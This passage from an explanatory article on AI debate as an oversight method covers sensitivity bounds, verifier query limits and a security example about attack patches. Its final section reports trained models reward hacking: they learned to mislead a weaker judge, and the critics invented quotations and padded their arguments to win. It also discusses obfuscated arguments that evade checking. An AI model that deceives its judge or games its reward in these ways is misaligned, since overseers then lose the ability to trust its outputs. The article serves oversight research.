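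The measure of sensitivity here is fractional block sensitivity, ρ. A sensitive block is a set of parts for which reversing Alice's answers would reverse the overall result. Bob gives each part a weight tᵢ ≥ 0, choosing the weights with the smallest total for which every sensitive block's weights add up to at least 1. That total is ρ, and Bob picks part i with probability tᵢ/ρ. If Alice's claim is false, her wrong answers form a sensitive block, so he picks one of them with probability at least 1/ρ.

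With 66 supporting papers, any 17 of them form a sensitive block. The best choice is to give each a weight of 1/17, so ρ = 66/17, or about 3.9. For a large number of papers, a two-thirds majority gives ρ = 4. With 50 supporting papers out of 99, each needs a weight of 1, so ρ = 50. The ρ found this way is also the smallest value for which the decomposition is ρ-stable. There can be up to 2^q sensitive blocks, too many to list for 99 parts, but for a majority vote Bob can use the symmetry between the papers.

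If Alice's original claim is false, Bob exposes her with probability at least 1/ρ^d. For q = 99, ρ = 4 and d = 3, this bound is 1/64, and the full argument has 99³ = 970,299 basic claims. Running the debate 293 times catches a false claim with probability 99% and takes at most 293 human judgements. An honest Alice also saves work, because she answers 297 subclaims per run, or about 87,000 in total.

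The guarantee holds for each individual question, unlike in prover-estimator debate. Honesty is also each debater's best strategy whatever the other does, which Li and colleagues expect to make training more stable. Bob doesn't have to solve any of the subproblems, but an honest Alice does, and she needs a decomposition that isn't too sensitive.

Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol that treats human judgement as a black box can do substantially better. Suppose every step of the argument has a sensitivity of at least ρ and all the basic claims are different. A verifier with an error probability of at most 1/3 then needs at least ρ^d/3 answers about basic claims, which is 22 for ρ = 4 and d = 3. This is because, if the verifier asks m questions, there is always a set of basic claims that it examines with probability at most m/ρ^d, and changing the expert's answers on that set makes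 a true conclusion false. The verifier therefore rarely notices the change.

The bound is on the total number of questions Bob and the judge ask, so it is compatible with doubly efficient debate, in which the judge asks only one question but the debaters go through all the basic claims.

### The cost of "for every"

Alternating claims do badly on this measure because of their "for every" steps. A "for every" step is true only if all its parts are true, so a single false part makes it false. Each part therefore needs a weight of 1, and ρ equals the number of parts, the highest value possible. A "there exists" step adds no burden, because Alice can name the part that makes it true and Bob pursues that part, so its sensitivity is 1.

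If an expert's judgement replaces φ, the operator's claim that every attack has a patch that stops every follow-up has a sensitivity of 2²⁰ · 1 · 2²⁰ = 2⁴⁰, which is the number of evaluations needed to check the full table of patches. The negation, that some attack defeats every patch, has a sensitivity of 1 · 2²⁰ · 1 = 2²⁰, the number of rows in the sceptic's table of replies. Splitting the strings into bits gives the same result, because each of the 40 "for every" bits contributes a factor of 2.

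By the lower bound, verifying the operator's claim takes at least 370 billion expert judgements, and verifying its negation takes about 350,000, so the sampling protocol needs no fewer judgements than checking the tables. A challenger who happens to recognize the one attack without a patch can still win an ordinary debate with a single judgement, but no protocol can guarantee that they will recognize it.

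A claim about most cases is much less sensitive. If Alice says that two thirds of the follow-ups fail, Bob can check with ρ = 4 that a majority fail. But an attacker would choose one of the follow-ups that succeed, so this claim is of little use for security.

The operator may do better with a general reason than with a list of cases. If a patch disconnects the machine from the network, all follow-ups over the network fail for the same reason. An argument for this might have 20 steps, all of which have to be correct, so it is also as sensitive as possible for its size. But people can check all 20. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest requiring machine-checkable proofs for mathematical subclaims and using prover-estimator debate for the rest.

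Unstable steps also occur outside explicit "for every" claims. AISI expects most real computations to have at least one. For example, a debater may start by spelling out what a question means, and a mistake there ruins everything that follows. Error correction can make some unstable computations stable, and AISI asks whether something similar is possible for arguments in natural language.

### What trained debaters do

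The direct evidence for obfuscated arguments comes from Barnes and Christiano's human debaters. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) trained a language model to debate solutions to competition-style mathematics problems before a weaker model as judge. One copy of the model wrote a solution and another criticized it. On new problems, accuracy peaked at 74.7% with debate training, compared with 72.6% for training with the same judge but no critic, and 77.3% for training with the correct answers. Accuracy stayed near its peak with a critic but fell without one, as the model learned to mislead the judge.

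These debates had two or three turns and didn't recursively split solutions into subclaims, so they don't test whether trained debaters discover obfuscation. The critics did learn cruder tricks, such as objecting to ambiguous wording in the problems. When the researchers weakened the judge further, the critics routinely invented quotations, which the judge often believed. In early experiments without a word limit, the critics wrote at great length and won almost every debate. A debater that can win with such tricks has little reason to learn obfuscation, so its absence here would be weak evidence that debaters wouldn't learn it when facing a judge who sees through the tricks.

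Kenton and colleagues also trained critics with the correct answers. The critics learned to distinguish right solutions from wrong ones accurately, but they improved only slowly when the reward depended on convincing the judge of the correct verdict. Even without an obfuscated argument, a critic that knew a solution was wrong could still lose the debate.
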